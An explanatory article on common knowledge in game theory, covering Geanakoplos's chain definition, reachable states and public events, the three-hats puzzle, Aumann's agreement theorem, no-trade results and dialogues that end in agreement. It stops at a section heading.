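# Common Knowledge in Game Theory: Geanakoplos's Definition, What It Demands of Agents, and Its Weaker Forms

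## What is the difference between everyone knowing something and its being common knowledge?

Common knowledge is a concept from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions in which each person's result depends on what others do. A fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The everyday phrase is looser and covers things like the facts in an encyclopedia. Economists, philosophers, linguists and computer scientists use the concept mostly to explain how people coordinate, such as when they keep up a convention, follow a conversation, or do something together that none of them would try alone. *Common Knowledge*, by the economist John Geanakoplos (1992), surveys what follows when people have common knowledge of events, of one another's actions and of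 one another's reasoning. Some of the results are puzzling, and they depend on the difference between a fact that everyone knows and a fact that is common knowledge.

A fact is *mutual knowledge* when everyone knows it, whether or not anyone knows that the others do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of students who each arrive at class knowing that the instructor, Peter, will be late. Each may think she is the only one who knows. Then one student says aloud, "Peter told me he will be late again." Nobody learns anything new about Peter, but the fact becomes common knowledge. Because the students all heard the remark together, each now knows that the others know, knows that they know that she knows, and so on without end. The little boy's remark in Hans Christian Andersen's story of the emperor had a similar effect. As Pinker observes in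 *Why Authoritarians Fear Common Knowledge*, the boy told the onlookers nothing they could not already see, but their deference still turned to ridicule.

Lederman (2017), in *Common Knowledge*, illustrates the difference with a pair of cases from the philosopher Daniel Greco. Each student in a class writes down the name of a US state without communicating with the others. If they all write the same state, and it isn't the one they are in, each student gets $10. In the first case, the professor mentions to the whole class beforehand that she grew up in Maine. In the second, she whispers this to each student in turn, adding that she is telling nobody else. All the students know where she grew up in both cases. Maine is the obvious thing to write in the first case, but in the second, a student who writes it has no particular reason to expect the others to do the same.

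### States, events and partitions

Game theorists make the difference between the whisper and the announcement precise by starting from a list of possible situations. A *state of the world*, usually written ω (omega), is a complete description of one such situation, including what each agent knows and does. For the class, one state might be "the instructor is late, everyone has heard, and nobody has spoken". An *event* is a set of states, and it occurs when the true state is in the set. "The instructor is late" is the event that contains every state in which the instructor is late.

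Agent i's *possibility set* at ω, written P_i(ω), contains the states that i's information does not rule out when the true state is ω. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, and most economists since have used a model in which these sets form an *information partition*, a division of all the states into non-overlapping cells. Agent i always knows which cell contains the true state but can never tell apart two states in the same cell, so P_i(ω) is the cell that contains ω. Agent i *knows* E at ω when P_i(ω) is contained in E, that is, when E occurs in every state that i has not ruled out.

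This definition has some consequences that are worth spelling out.

- The true state always lies in its own cell, so nobody can know something false.
- If i knows E at ω, then i has the same cell, and so also knows E, at every other state that i considers possible. Hence i knows that i knows E.
- The same argument applies to ignorance: an agent who does not know E knows that she does not know it.

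The last of these is a lot to ask of real people, who often don't know something because they have never considered the possibility.

An event is *self-evident* to i if it cannot occur without i knowing it. Such an event must be a union of whole cells of i's partition. If it contained only part of a cell, then at any state in that part i would consider a state outside the event possible, and so would not know that the event had occurred.

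Working out what i knows about j's knowledge also requires assuming that i knows how j's information divides up the states. Aumann argued that this assumption does not limit what can be modelled, since the full description of a state already includes how each person comes by information. If i is unsure what j can observe, the modeller adds more states, some in which j observes one thing and some in which j observes another.

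### The numbers from 1 to 8

In a small example, the states are the whole numbers from 1 to 8. Agent i learns only whether the number is odd or even, so i's cells are {1,3,5,7} and {2,4,6,8}. Agent j learns only whether the number is greater than 2, so j's cells are {1,2} and {3,4,5,6,7,8}. The event E is {1,2,3,5,7}, which contains 1 and the primes up to 8.

| True number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
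|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E occurs | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| i knows E | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| j knows E | yes | yes | no | no | no | no | no | no |

If the true number is 1, agent i's cell is {1,3,5,7} and agent j's cell is {1,2}. Both cells lie entirely in E, so both agents know E, and E is mutual knowledge.

At state 1, both agents know E, but neither knows that the other does. "j knows E" is itself an event, since it is true in some states and false in others. The bottom row of the table shows that it is the event {1,2}. For i to know it, i's whole cell would have to lie inside {1,2}, and it doesn't. As far as i can tell, the number might be 3, and then j's cell would be {3,...,8}, which includes numbers such as 4 that are not in E. So i does not know that j knows E. Likewise, "i knows E" is the event {1,3,5,7}, which does not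 contain all of j's cell {1,2}. As far as j can tell, the number might be 2, and then i would have learned only that it is even.

(State 1 is also the only state at which both know E. So "E is mutual knowledge" is the event {1}, and since neither agent ever has a cell as small as that, neither can ever know that it has occurred.)

Next, suppose that somebody trustworthy announces, in front of both agents, whether the number is in E. The announcement splits i's even cell into {2} and {4,6,8}, and j's upper cell into {3,5,7} and {4,6,8}. If the true number is 1, i's cell is still {1,3,5,7} and j's is still {1,2}, so neither agent has learned anything about the number. But the announcement changed their cells at other numbers. If the number were 3, j would now know E as well. So i, who cannot rule out 3, can now be sure that j knows E. Likewise, j can now be sure that i knows E. The students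 in the classroom were in this position after their classmate spoke up. E is also now self-evident to both agents, while before it was self-evident to neither.

### Probabilities and games

Knowledge in this sense is all or nothing, but people mostly have to act on degrees of belief. A *prior* is a probability distribution over the states that represents an agent's beliefs before any information arrives. Aumann made the strong assumption that both people in his model have the same one, a *common prior*. He took the justification from the game theorist John Harsanyi, who argued that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for holding different probabilities, so any difference in their beliefs must come from what they have learned. An obvious objection is that people who respect each other's opinions do disagree, often heartily, about how likely things are. Aumann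 granted this but thought it inconclusive, because each may suspect the other of systematic bias in working out the probabilities.

When information arrives, each agent replaces the prior with a *conditional probability* by discarding the states outside the current cell and rescaling the rest. Agent i's probability for an event A at state ω is p(A ∩ P_i(ω)) / p(P_i(ω)), the prior probability of the part of the cell that lies in A divided by that of the whole cell. If each of the eight numbers has prior probability 1/8, E has probability 5/8 before anyone learns anything. If the number is 3, i gives E probability 1, while j gives it probability 1/2 because three of the six numbers in j's cell are in E.

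A *Bayesian game* adds choices and payoffs. *Game Theoretic Analysis*, a set of lecture slides by Leyton-Brown and Wright, defines it as a set of agents, a set of games that differ only in their payoffs, a common prior over those games, and a partition of the games for each agent. Each agent observes which cell of its partition contains the true game and chooses on that basis. In a small example built on the eight numbers, agents i and j each choose Go or Stay. Staying always gives a payoff of 0. Going gives 1 if the other agent also goes and E has occurred, and −2 otherwise. When the number is in E, this is a coordination game, because both agents want to go together and neither wants to go alone.

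A *strategy* in such a game is a plan with an action for each of the agent's cells. In a *Bayesian Nash equilibrium*, every agent, in every cell, takes the action with the highest expected payoff, given the strategies of the others and the probabilities conditional on that cell. (The formula in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Static Games of Incomplete Information* is a sum over everything the others might have learned, weighted by those probabilities.) In the case where i can see only odd or even and j can see only whether the number exceeds 2, it isn't hard to find every equilibrium:

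- When the number is even, only 2 is in E, so i succeeds by going with probability at most 1/4. The expected payoff is at most 1/4 − 2 × 3/4 = −5/4, so i stays.
- Half the numbers in each of j's cells are odd. Since i goes only on odd numbers, if at all, j succeeds by going with probability at most 1/2. The expected payoff is at most 1/2 − 2 × 1/2 = −1/2, so j always stays.
- Since j never goes, i has nobody to go with on the odd numbers, and stays there too.

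So in the only equilibrium, both agents stay put whatever the number is, even when it is 1 and each of them knows that E has occurred and that they would both gain by going together.

After the public announcement, there is a second equilibrium in which both agents go on every number in E. Each knows that E has occurred and can count on the other knowing it, and each earns 1 by going instead of 0 by staying. At the number 1, the agents have the same information about the number as before, yet they can now both go in equilibrium. Staying put is still an equilibrium, so the announcement makes coordination possible but doesn't guarantee it. The lecture slides in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Common Knowledge* make the general point that, in games with two players and two actions, players can let their choices depend on a private signal only if it gives them suitable *higher-order beliefs*, meaning beliefs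 about what the other player believes.

### Where the idea came from

Before economists took up common knowledge, the philosopher David Lewis gave it its first full philosophical analysis in *Convention* (1969). As the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science recounts, he drew on games like one Thomas Schelling described in 1960, in which two people who cannot talk win a prize if both name "heads" or both name "tails". Lewis later called the term "common knowledge" "unfortunate", since nothing guarantees that what people share in this way is knowledge, or even true. Also in 1969, Friedell's *On the structure of shared awareness* treated sentences of the form "A thinks B thinks ..." as an algebra and defined a "common opinion" operator. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an earlier version from 1967 was the first mathematical treatment of the idea. Aumann introduced the version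 with partitions in 1976, in a four-page article whose main result is that two people with a common prior cannot have common knowledge that they assign different probabilities to the same event. Cubitt and Sugden (2003), in *Common Knowledge, Salience and Convention*, argue that game theory took the concept from these later, independent formulations and so overlooked some of the best of Lewis's work, in particular his account of how people come to have common knowledge. Geanakoplos gathered and extended the results since Aumann for economists, in the 1992 survey and a 1994 chapter for the *Handbook of Game Theory*, which Lederman still recommends to readers who want the mathematics.

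## How does Geanakoplos define common knowledge?

Geanakoplos describes common knowledge as the limit of "a potentially infinite chain of reasoning about knowledge", and his formal definition builds the chain one agent at a time. At the state ω, the first agent, i1, considers the states in P_i1(ω) possible. Since i1 doesn't know which of these is the true state, i1 can work out what a second agent, i2, might consider possible only by taking the union of the sets P_i2(ω′), the states i2 considers possible at ω′, for every ω′ in P_i1(ω). This union, written P_i2(P_i1(ω)), contains every state that, for all i1 knows, i2 considers possible. A third agent adds another layer in the same way, and the same agent can appear more than once in the chain.

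An event E is *common knowledge* at ω if, for every finite sequence of agents i1, i2, ..., in, the set P_in(...P_i2(P_i1(ω))) lies inside E.

Each sequence of agents corresponds to one sentence of the informal definition. Agent i1 knows that i2 knows E exactly when i2's cell lies inside E at every state that i1 considers possible, or equivalently, when the union of those cells lies inside E. The first agent in the sentence is the innermost one in the formula. Longer sentences repeat the same step. If every sequence of length N meets this condition, E is *level-N knowledge*, meaning that "everyone knows that everyone knows ..." holds with N repetitions of "everyone knows". Common knowledge requires this for every N.

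In the example with the numbers from 1 to 8, i's cell at 1 contains both 1 and 3, and j's cells are {1,2} and {3,4,5,6,7,8}. So before the announcement, P_j(P_i(1)) is all eight numbers. The event E = {1,2,3,5,7} does not contain all of them, so E fails the test for common knowledge at the second layer.

### Reachable states

There are infinitely many sequences to check, so it helps to draw the state space as a graph, with a dot for each state and a line between any two states that lie in the same cell of some agent's partition. A state ω′ is *reachable* from ω if a path of finitely many lines leads from ω to ω′. M(ω) is the set of all states reachable from ω, including ω itself.

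M(ω) is the set of all states reachable from ω through any chain of agents' cells. If a path from ω first crosses a cell of i1, then a cell of i2, and so on up to in, the states where it can end are exactly those in P_in(...P_i1(ω)). So a state is reachable from ω exactly when some agent thinks that another may think that another may think (and so on) that it is possible.

By the theorem that characterises common knowledge, E is common knowledge at ω exactly when M(ω) lies inside E, and M(ω) is the smallest *public event* containing ω. A public event is self-evident to every agent, meaning that every agent knows it whenever it occurs.

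The first part follows almost directly from the definition. E is common knowledge at ω when all the chain sets lie inside E, which happens exactly when their union, M(ω), lies inside E.

The second part takes three short steps.

- M(ω) contains ω, because the true state always lies in its own cell.
- M(ω) is public. Take any state ω′ in M(ω) and any agent i. Every state in P_i(ω′) is one line away from ω′, so it too is reachable from ω. Hence i's whole cell at ω′ lies in M(ω), and i knows M(ω) there.
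- No smaller public event contains ω. If F is public and contains ω, then P_i1(ω) lies inside F, because F is self-evident to i1. At each state of P_i1(ω), agent i2's cell also lies inside F, because F is self-evident to i2, and so on along the chain. Every chain set therefore lies inside F, and so does M(ω).

Together, the two parts give a third form of the definition, in which E is common knowledge at ω exactly when some public event contains ω and lies inside E. If such an event exists, it contains M(ω), so M(ω) lies inside E. Conversely, if M(ω) lies inside E, then M(ω) is itself the required public event.

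With a finite number of states, common knowledge can be checked in a finite number of steps. The search starts with ω alone, adds every cell of every agent that overlaps the set so far, and repeats until nothing changes. Every round before the last adds at least one state, so with eight states at most seven rounds can add anything. For the number 1 before the announcement, the search ends with all eight numbers, so the only event that is common knowledge is the trivial one, "the number is between 1 and 8". After the announcement, the search from 1 adds 3, 5 and 7 from i's cell and 2 from j's. It then stops, because no cell now contains both a number in E and a number outside it, so M(1) is exactly E.

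It can be even quicker to guess a public event and verify it. This requires checking only the first level of knowledge, that every agent knows the event at each state in it. If they do, all the higher levels follow, so a person can see that something is common knowledge without thinking through even the third level.

A finite state space also limits the number of levels that matter. Fagin, Halpern and colleagues explain in *Common knowledge revisited* (1996) that if each agent can be in only finitely many informational conditions, common knowledge coincides with level-N knowledge for some large enough N. The size of N depends on the model, and the hats puzzle gives an idea of how it grows.

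### Three red hats

Three girls sit in a circle, each wearing a hat that is either red or white. Each girl sees the other two hats but not her own. All three hats are red. The teacher goes round the circle, asking each girl in turn the color of her own hat. A right answer earns a prize, and a wrong one brings a penalty large enough to rule out guessing. However many times the teacher goes round, every girl passes. Then the teacher remarks that at least one of the hats is red, which all the girls can already see, and starts again. This time the first girl passes, the second girl passes, and the third girl says "red".

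Graham (2005), in *Hats*, a note based on Geanakoplos's article, draws this as a cube. Each state is a string of three digits, one for each girl, with 1 for red and 0 for white. The eight possible strings are the corners of the cube, and the true state is 111. A girl can't tell apart two states that differ only in her own digit, so the first girl's partition is {000,100}, {010,110}, {001,101} and {011,111}. These pairs are the four edges that run in one direction. The second and third girls' pairs are the edges that run in the other two directions.

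Before the remark, every corner is reachable from every other. At 111, the first girl can't rule out 011. If the state were 011, the second girl couldn't rule out 001, and if it were 001, the third girl couldn't rule out 000. So the first girl doesn't know that the second girl knows that the third girl knows that there is a red hat. The all-white corner, 000, is three steps from 111, so "at least one hat is red" is level-2 knowledge but not level-3 knowledge. With n red hats, the all-white corner of the n-dimensional cube is n steps away, and the fact is level-(n−1) knowledge but not level-n knowledge. Fagin and colleagues state the same result for the "muddy children" version of the puzzle, in which children see the mud on other foreheads but not on their own.

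The first round of passing is uninformative because every girl would pass in every state. Whatever the true state, each girl's cell contains one state in which her hat is red and one in which it is white, so everyone already knew that she would pass.

The teacher's remark rules out 000, which cuts the three edges that meet there. If all the hats had been white, the teacher would have announced that instead. None of these edges touches 111 or a corner next to it, so each girl's cell at the true state is the same as before, and no girl has learned anything about the hats. The remark does change what the girls would know at 100, 010 and 001. At 111, no girl considers any of these states possible, but each girl thinks that another girl may consider one of them possible. If the state were 001, the third girl would see two white hats and would now know that hers was red.

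From then on, every "I don't know" cuts more of the graph:

| What everyone hears | States it rules out | Edges cut | Separate pieces of the graph afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher's remark | 000 | 3 | {000} and the other seven states |
| The first girl passes | 100 | 2 | {000}, {100} and the other six |
| The second girl passes | 010 and 110 | 2 | {000}, {100}, {010,110} and {001,011,101,111} |

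The first girl would have answered at 100, since she would have seen two white hats and known that there was at least one red one. Her pass therefore tells everyone that the state isn't 100. The second girl would have answered "red" at 010 for the same reason. She would also have answered "red" at 110, because if her hat had been white, the state would have been 100 and the first girl would have answered. So when the second girl passes as well, both states are ruled out. In the piece that still contains 111, the last digit is always 1. It is therefore common knowledge that the third girl's hat is red before she answers, and nobody learns anything from her answer. The first two girls still have two edges each in this piece, and they pass forever because nothing anybody says will cut those edges.

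The order of the answers matters a good deal. If all three girls answer at once, as the muddy children do, the first round of "I don't know" rules out 100, 010 and 001 together. The second round rules out 110, 101 and 011, leaving 111 on its own, and at the third question all three girls answer "red". (Both versions take for granted that the girls reason faultlessly and can rely on one another to do so.)

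### Aumann, Milgrom and Lewis

Aumann defined common knowledge in 1976 using the *meet* of the agents' partitions, the finest partition in which every cell is, for each agent, a union of that agent's cells. In the hats puzzle, the cells of the meet are the separate pieces listed in the last column of the table. Under this definition, E is common knowledge at ω if E includes the cell of the meet that contains ω. That cell is M(ω), so Aumann's version differs from Geanakoplos's chains only in presentation. Aumann also gave the chains informally in the first lines of the 1976 article.

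The term "public event" goes back to Paul Milgrom in 1981, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and Ken Binmore and Adam Brandenburger later used "common truism" for the same thing. Gilbert Harman, and then Jon Barwise more formally, proposed a related but circular definition, in which E is common knowledge when people are in a situation X where everyone knows both E and that they are in X. The circularity is harmless because, in a partition model, the events X that fit this description are exactly the public events inside E, and the largest of them is the event that E is common knowledge.

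Lewis's version, from 1969, looks much like the public-event form. In the encyclopedia's reconstruction, E is common knowledge if there is some state of affairs A, the *basis*, that meets three conditions:

- everyone knows that A holds;
- anyone who knows that A holds also knows that everyone knows it;
- anyone who knows that A holds also knows E.

In the classroom, A could be the fact that a student has told everyone there that Peter will be late. Lewis also required people to know that they share standards of reasoning and background information, so that each can expect the others to draw the same conclusions from A. The whole infinite hierarchy follows from these conditions. In a partition model, M(ω) is a natural choice of basis.

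Scholars dispute how close the two accounts are. In a partition model, anyone who knows A also knows every event that contains A, so her step from A to such an event E needs no explanation. Lewis used a separate relation for this step, in which A *indicates* E to someone if having reason to believe A would thereby give her reason to believe E. A student who hears the remark has reason to think Peter will be late only if she trusts the speaker, and to go further up the hierarchy she needs reason to think that the others trust the speaker too. Cubitt and Sugden think Lewis's and Aumann's accounts are irreconcilable, and their reconstruction of Lewis doesn't use states of the world. In 2005, Sillari tried to reconcile the two by giving each person, at each state, a list of the events she is aware of. She actually believes an event only if she has reason to believe it and it is on her list. Lewis's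 account also doesn't require knowledge to form a partition. Geanakoplos's version is easier to calculate with, but it doesn't answer Lewis's question of why people who share some evidence should expect one another to interpret it the same way.

### Do the agents have to know one another's partitions?

To work out P_j(P_i(ω)), i has to know j's cells, and for longer chains she has to know that j knows hers, and so on. The definition of common knowledge therefore seems to presuppose that the partitions themselves are common knowledge. If so, the model can't describe people who are unsure what others can observe, as most people are in real life.

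Geanakoplos, like Aumann, replies by enlarging the state space until the states also record what each person can observe. Suppose the second girl may have been daydreaming when the teacher made the remark, and the other two can't tell. The cube's eight states become sixteen, since each pattern of hats now has two versions, one in which she heard the remark and one in which she didn't. She knows which version she is in. If she missed the remark, her old edge between 000 and 010 remains.

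On the larger graph, it is no longer common knowledge that there is a red hat, even if the second girl was listening. At 111, the first girl can't rule out that the state is 011 and the second girl missed the remark. If so, the third girl couldn't rule out 010 with the remark missed, and in that state the second girl couldn't rule out 000. So the first girl doesn't know that the third girl knows that the second girl knows that there is a red hat. The enlarged model handles uncertainty about someone else's partition with the same definitions as before.

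But the larger model also has partitions. In the sixteen-state version, the second girl is certain that the others don't know whether she heard. If she suspects that the third girl was watching her, the modeller has to enlarge the space again, to thirty-two states. Further doubts can follow, so is any state space large enough to contain every doubt anybody could have?

One approach is to construct the states instead of assuming them. Samet, for example, takes a state to be a set of propositions, including propositions about knowledge, and derives the agents' information from how the propositions are related. Another approach is to write out an infinite hierarchy of beliefs for each agent. The first level gives the agent's beliefs about the basic facts, such as the colors of the hats. The second gives her beliefs about the facts and the others' first-level beliefs, the third adds her beliefs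 about the others' second-level beliefs, and so on. Each level is one more enlargement, so the full hierarchy contains countably many enlargements (one for each of the numbers 1, 2, 3, ...). No further level is needed if an agent's whole hierarchy determines what she believes about the other agents' whole hierarchies.

Mertens and Zamir (1985), in *Formulation of Bayesian analysis for games with incomplete information*, showed that Harsanyi's infinite hierarchies of beliefs do close in this way when the beliefs are probabilities, and that a game with finitely many states can approximate any game of this kind. Their proof relied on topological assumptions about the spaces involved. Heifetz and Samet (1998), in *Topology-Free Typology of Beliefs*, proved without those assumptions that there is a universal space, one that includes every possible type of agent.

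When knowledge is all-or-nothing, a countable hierarchy can leave out some of what a person knows. Suppose that Ann and Bob might share any finite number of levels of knowledge of some fact, as far as Carol knows. In one situation, she is certain that they don't have common knowledge of it. In another, she considers it possible that they do. No finite level of the hierarchy distinguishes the two situations, because in both of them Carol doesn't know whether Ann and Bob share at least ten levels, or at least a million.

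If Carol has probabilities instead, the two situations differ at the finite levels. In the first, the probability she gives to Ann and Bob sharing at least n levels must shrink towards 0 as n grows. In the second, it never falls below the probability she gives to their having common knowledge. In *Knowledge Spaces with Arbitrarily High Rank*, Heifetz and Samet (1998) trace this contrast between probability and knowledge to a property they call continuity. The probabilities of events at the finite levels determine the probability of their limit, but someone can know the limit of a sequence of events without knowing any event in the sequence.

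A modeller could deal with Carol by adding one more level after all the finite ones, but further gaps would appear however many levels were added. Heifetz and Samet prove this with a coin toss and two players addicted to alcohol, each of whom is either sober or drunk at each stage. A player who is sober at the first stage knows how the coin landed. One who is sober at the next stage knows whether the other was sober at the first, and so on. Before the end of any infinite run of stages, each player becomes drunk and stays drunk for the rest of the run. A player who is sober just after the run learns whether the other's last spell of drunkenness in it began at an odd or an even stage, which nothing earlier in the run could have revealed. The players can then be uncertain about this new fact, and the stages continue through one infinite run after another.

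This gives knowledge models whose longest informative descriptions are as long as one likes, even well beyond countable length. Heifetz and Samet also show that no map from a model into one with shorter descriptions preserves what the players know. A universal model would therefore have to contain descriptions longer than its own longest, so none exists. They note that Fagin had independently proved much the same about the length of descriptions in *A quantitative analysis of modal logic*, without an explicit construction.

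Geanakoplos had worked on the same question with three computer scientists. *The hierarchical approach to modeling knowledge and common knowledge* (Geanakoplos, Vardi and colleagues, 1999) gives conditions under which a countable hierarchy completely describes the agents' uncertainty. The probabilistic approach satisfies one of these conditions. Without such a condition, whether a countable hierarchy is enough can depend on how rich the underlying states are and, if the hierarchy only has to cover "interesting" events, on which events count as interesting.

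So the reply to the worry about partitions works against any particular doubt. If someone objects that the second girl may not have heard, or that the third girl may have been watching her, the modeller can move to a larger space that includes that possibility, and the theorem about M(ω) applies there unchanged. A modeller who works with probabilities can even cover all such doubts in advance in a single space, but one who works with knowledge can't, because every space leaves out some possible pattern of who knows what.

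## What follows when agents' actions are common knowledge?

People seldom tell each other everything they know, but their actions can reveal some of it. When a trader names a price, a detective makes an arrest or a forecaster publishes a probability, the action depends on private information and so reveals some of it to anyone watching. Geanakoplos shows in his survey that if the agents' actions are common knowledge, the agents act exactly as they would if they all had the same information.

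### The sure-thing principle

The theorem is about agents who follow a *decision rule* ψ (psi), which assigns an action to every event. The action ψ(A) is what the agent would do if she knew only that A had occurred. At the state ω, agent i knows P_i(ω), so her action is ψ_i(P_i(ω)).

A rule satisfies the *sure-thing principle* if, whenever it assigns the same action to two events that have no states in common, it also assigns that action to their union. The same then holds for any finite number of non-overlapping events. Bonanno and Nehring (1997), in *Agreeing to Disagree: A Survey*, give the example of a detective, Alice, who has found a blood stain. She would arrest the butler if the stain were type A, B, AB or O, though perhaps for a different reason in each case. So she should arrest him without sending the stain to the laboratory.

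Anyone who maximises expected payoff satisfies the principle. The expected payoff from an action given A∪B is a weighted average of its expected payoffs given A and given B, so an action that is best in both cases is also best when the agent can't tell which case she is in. If several actions tie for best, she has to break ties consistently. Stating a probability also satisfies the principle. If p(E | A) and p(E | B) both equal q, then p(E∩A) = q·p(A) and p(E∩B) = q·p(B). Adding the two equations and dividing by p(A∪B) gives p(E | A∪B) = q. The same calculation works for the expected value of any quantity.

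Suppose every agent's rule satisfies the principle, and it is common knowledge at ω that each agent i takes action a_i. By the theorem, there is a single event F such that ψ_i(F) = a_i for every agent i.

The event F is M(ω), the set of states reachable from ω. Since i's action is common knowledge, i takes the action a_i at every state in M(ω). Since M(ω) is a public event, it is a union of whole cells of i's partition, and i's rule assigns a_i to each cell. By the sure-thing principle, the rule also assigns a_i to M(ω). The argument works for every agent, and M(ω) is the same for all of them.

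The coordination game with the numbers from 1 to 8 has an equilibrium where both agents go after the public announcement. In that equilibrium, when the number is 1, it is common knowledge that both go. Agent i knows that the number is odd, and agent j knows that it is 1 or 2, but both would also go if they knew only that it was in {1,2,3,5,7}. So F usually contains less information than any agent has. The theorem implies that whatever each agent knows beyond F makes no difference to what she does, not that the agents have pooled what they know.

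### Agreeing to disagree, and betting

Aumann's theorem of 1976 follows at once. Let each agent's action be to state her probability for some event E. If the agents have a common prior, they all have the same decision rule, ψ(A) = p(E | A). If their stated probabilities are common knowledge, there is an event F for which each agent's probability is ψ(F), and ψ(F) is a single number. So two people with a common prior cannot have common knowledge that one of them gives E a probability of 1/2 and the other 1/3, however different their evidence is. (If the probabilities are only close to being common knowledge, they can differ a little.)

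Bonanno and Nehring credit the version with general decision rules to Cave (1983) and Bacharach (1985). Aumann later retold Bacharach's story about it. Alice and Bob, two detectives from the same police school, would reach the same conclusion from the same clues. They work on a murder separately. The night before they report, they tell each other whom they plan to arrest, but nothing about their clues. Once their plans are common knowledge, they must be planning to arrest the same person.

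But a sensible-looking rule can break the sure-thing principle. Moses and Nachum, whose objection Bonanno and Nehring describe, imagine three suspects, A, B and C, and a police rule for arrests. An officer who has ruled out exactly one suspect arrests whichever of the other two comes first in the alphabet, and an officer who has ruled out nobody makes no arrest. Columbo has ruled out C, so he plans to arrest A. Maigret's only clue is that Columbo has ruled out either B or C. Columbo would arrest A in both cases, so hearing his plan doesn't help Maigret, who still plans no arrest, and the two officers' plans are now common knowledge even though they differ.

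The rule breaks the principle because it assigns "arrest A" to "Columbo has ruled out B" and to "Columbo has ruled out C", but "no arrest" to their union. Moses and Nachum reply that the principle here applies the rule to an impossible situation, since Columbo could never be in Maigret's position of knowing that Columbo has ruled out one of the two but not which. The objection has force against general rules for action, but it does not affect the agreement theorem itself, because a prior gives E a probability conditional on any event with positive probability, including events that no agent could have as her information.

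A similar argument rules out some bets. Suppose that j will pay i the amount x, which varies with the state and may be negative. If it were common knowledge that both expect to gain, then x would have a positive average on each of i's cells in M(ω), and therefore on all of M(ω). But x would also have a negative average on each of j's cells, and therefore on all of M(ω), which is a contradiction. The argument requires the direction of the disagreement to be common knowledge. In an example from Bonanno and Nehring, a quantity is equally likely to be 1 or 3, and only j knows which. It is common knowledge that i expects 2 and that j expects something else, which is consistent because i doesn't know whether j expects more or less.

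Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, extended this result to markets. Their opening example is a grain trader who receives a private report on the crop halfway through the growing season and must decide whether to speculate in grain futures. Suppose that risk-averse traders have already traded until no further exchange could benefit all of them, and that each then receives some private news. Their beliefs will now usually differ, but if it is common knowledge that a new trade is feasible and that everybody is willing to make it, that trade must be one in which nothing is exchanged.

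The proof uses a hypothetical contract that the traders could have signed before the news arrived, to carry out the trade in the states in M(ω) and do nothing in any other state. Each trader expects to gain from the trade, or at least not to lose, on each of her cells in M(ω), so she would have been willing to sign. But the traders had already made every exchange that could benefit all of them, so there was no such contract left to sign. Insurance can't be the motive, since the earlier trades already provided it. The only remaining motive is the hope of winning a bet, and the others' willingness to take the other side is evidence that the bet is bad. Milton Harris called this the Groucho Marx theorem, after the joke about refusing to join any club that would have him as a member.

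Milgrom and Stokey's traders need only *concordant* beliefs, not a fully common prior. Beliefs are concordant when traders agree on how to interpret the news. They may disagree about how likely a poor harvest is, as long as they agree on how likely a given crop report would be if the harvest were poor. When markets reopen, prices can change without anyone trading. The change in relative prices "swamps" each trader's own news, so a trader who sees the price change gains nothing by also consulting the crop report.

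### Talking until the opinions agree

Common knowledge of opinions is a strong assumption, but conversation can bring it about. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023), in *Rational Dialogues*, recall their proof from 1982 that if two people with a common prior take turns stating their probabilities, they must eventually agree. An example with nine equally likely states shows how this happens. The two agents want to estimate a quantity x:

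| State | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 17 | −7 | −7 | −7 | 17 | −7 | −7 | −7 | 17 |

Agent i's cells are {1,2,3}, {4,5,6} and {7,8,9}. Agent j's are {1,2,3,4}, {5,6,7,8} and {9}. The true state is 1. In each round, i states its expected value of x, and then j states its own. At the start, i's expectation is (17 − 7 − 7)/3 = 1, and j's is (17 − 7 − 7 − 7)/4 = −1.

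| Announcement | States newly ruled out | Cell that splits |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1: i says 1 | none | none |
| Round 1: j says −1 | 9 | i's {7,8,9}, into {7,8} and {9} |
| Round 2: i says 1 | 7 and 8 | j's {5,6,7,8}, into {5,6} and {7,8} |
| Round 2: j says −1 | 5 and 6 | i's {4,5,6}, into {4} and {5,6} |
| Round 3: i says 1 | 4 | j's {1,2,3,4}, into {1,2,3} and {4} |
| Round 3: j says 1 | none | none |

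The first announcement is uninformative because i's expectation is 1 in all three cells. But j would have said 17 in state 9, so when j says −1, that rules out state 9. If the state were 7 or 8, i would now know that x was −7 and would say so, so i's second 1 rules out 7 and 8. Without those states, j would expect (17 − 7)/2 = 5 in state 5 or 6, so j's second −1 rules them out too. Then i's third 1 rules out 4, which leaves j with {1,2,3} and an expectation of 1.

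The opinions in the three rounds are therefore (1, −1), (1, −1) and (1, 1). Each announcement from j's first onwards changed what an agent would have said in other states, although the second round might look like a stalemate to a listener. Agent i's cell is {1,2,3} throughout, just as the first two girls' cells stay the same in the hats puzzle.

More generally, suppose that everybody repeatedly sees everybody's actions and that there are finitely many states. Geanakoplos gives the theorem that the actions are common knowledge after some finite number of periods. Observing actions can split an agent's cells, but only finitely many times, because in the end each cell would contain a single state. In the example, each agent starts with three cells and can have at most nine, so there can be at most twelve splits between them. After a full round in which no cell would split in any state, every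 agent could have predicted every action in that round. The event "i takes this action" is then a union of whole cells for every agent, so it is public, and the actions are common knowledge. The earlier theorem then applies, and the agents act as if they all had the same information. With infinitely many states, the cells could go on splitting forever, and the argument would give no finite date.

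The theorem puts no useful limit on how long agreement takes or on what people say along the way. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis prove that almost any finite exchange of probabilities can begin a conversation between two perfectly rational people with a common prior. In one of their examples, the two say 1/4 four times in total, and then both say 3/4. The only exception is that if one person gives a probability of 0 or 1, the other must agree at once. So a transcript of two people arguing can hardly ever show that they are irrational. The proof works backwards from the end of the conversation. At each step, it adds states to the model in which the next speaker would have been certain, and chooses the probabilities so that the person who speaks first would have said the same thing in every state.

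Agreement also doesn't have to bring people closer to the truth. In a story in Bonanno and Nehring's survey, two scientists start by assigning a probability of 75% to a false proposition. They do different experiments and exchange their updated probabilities until they agree on 78%.

### When agreement wastes information

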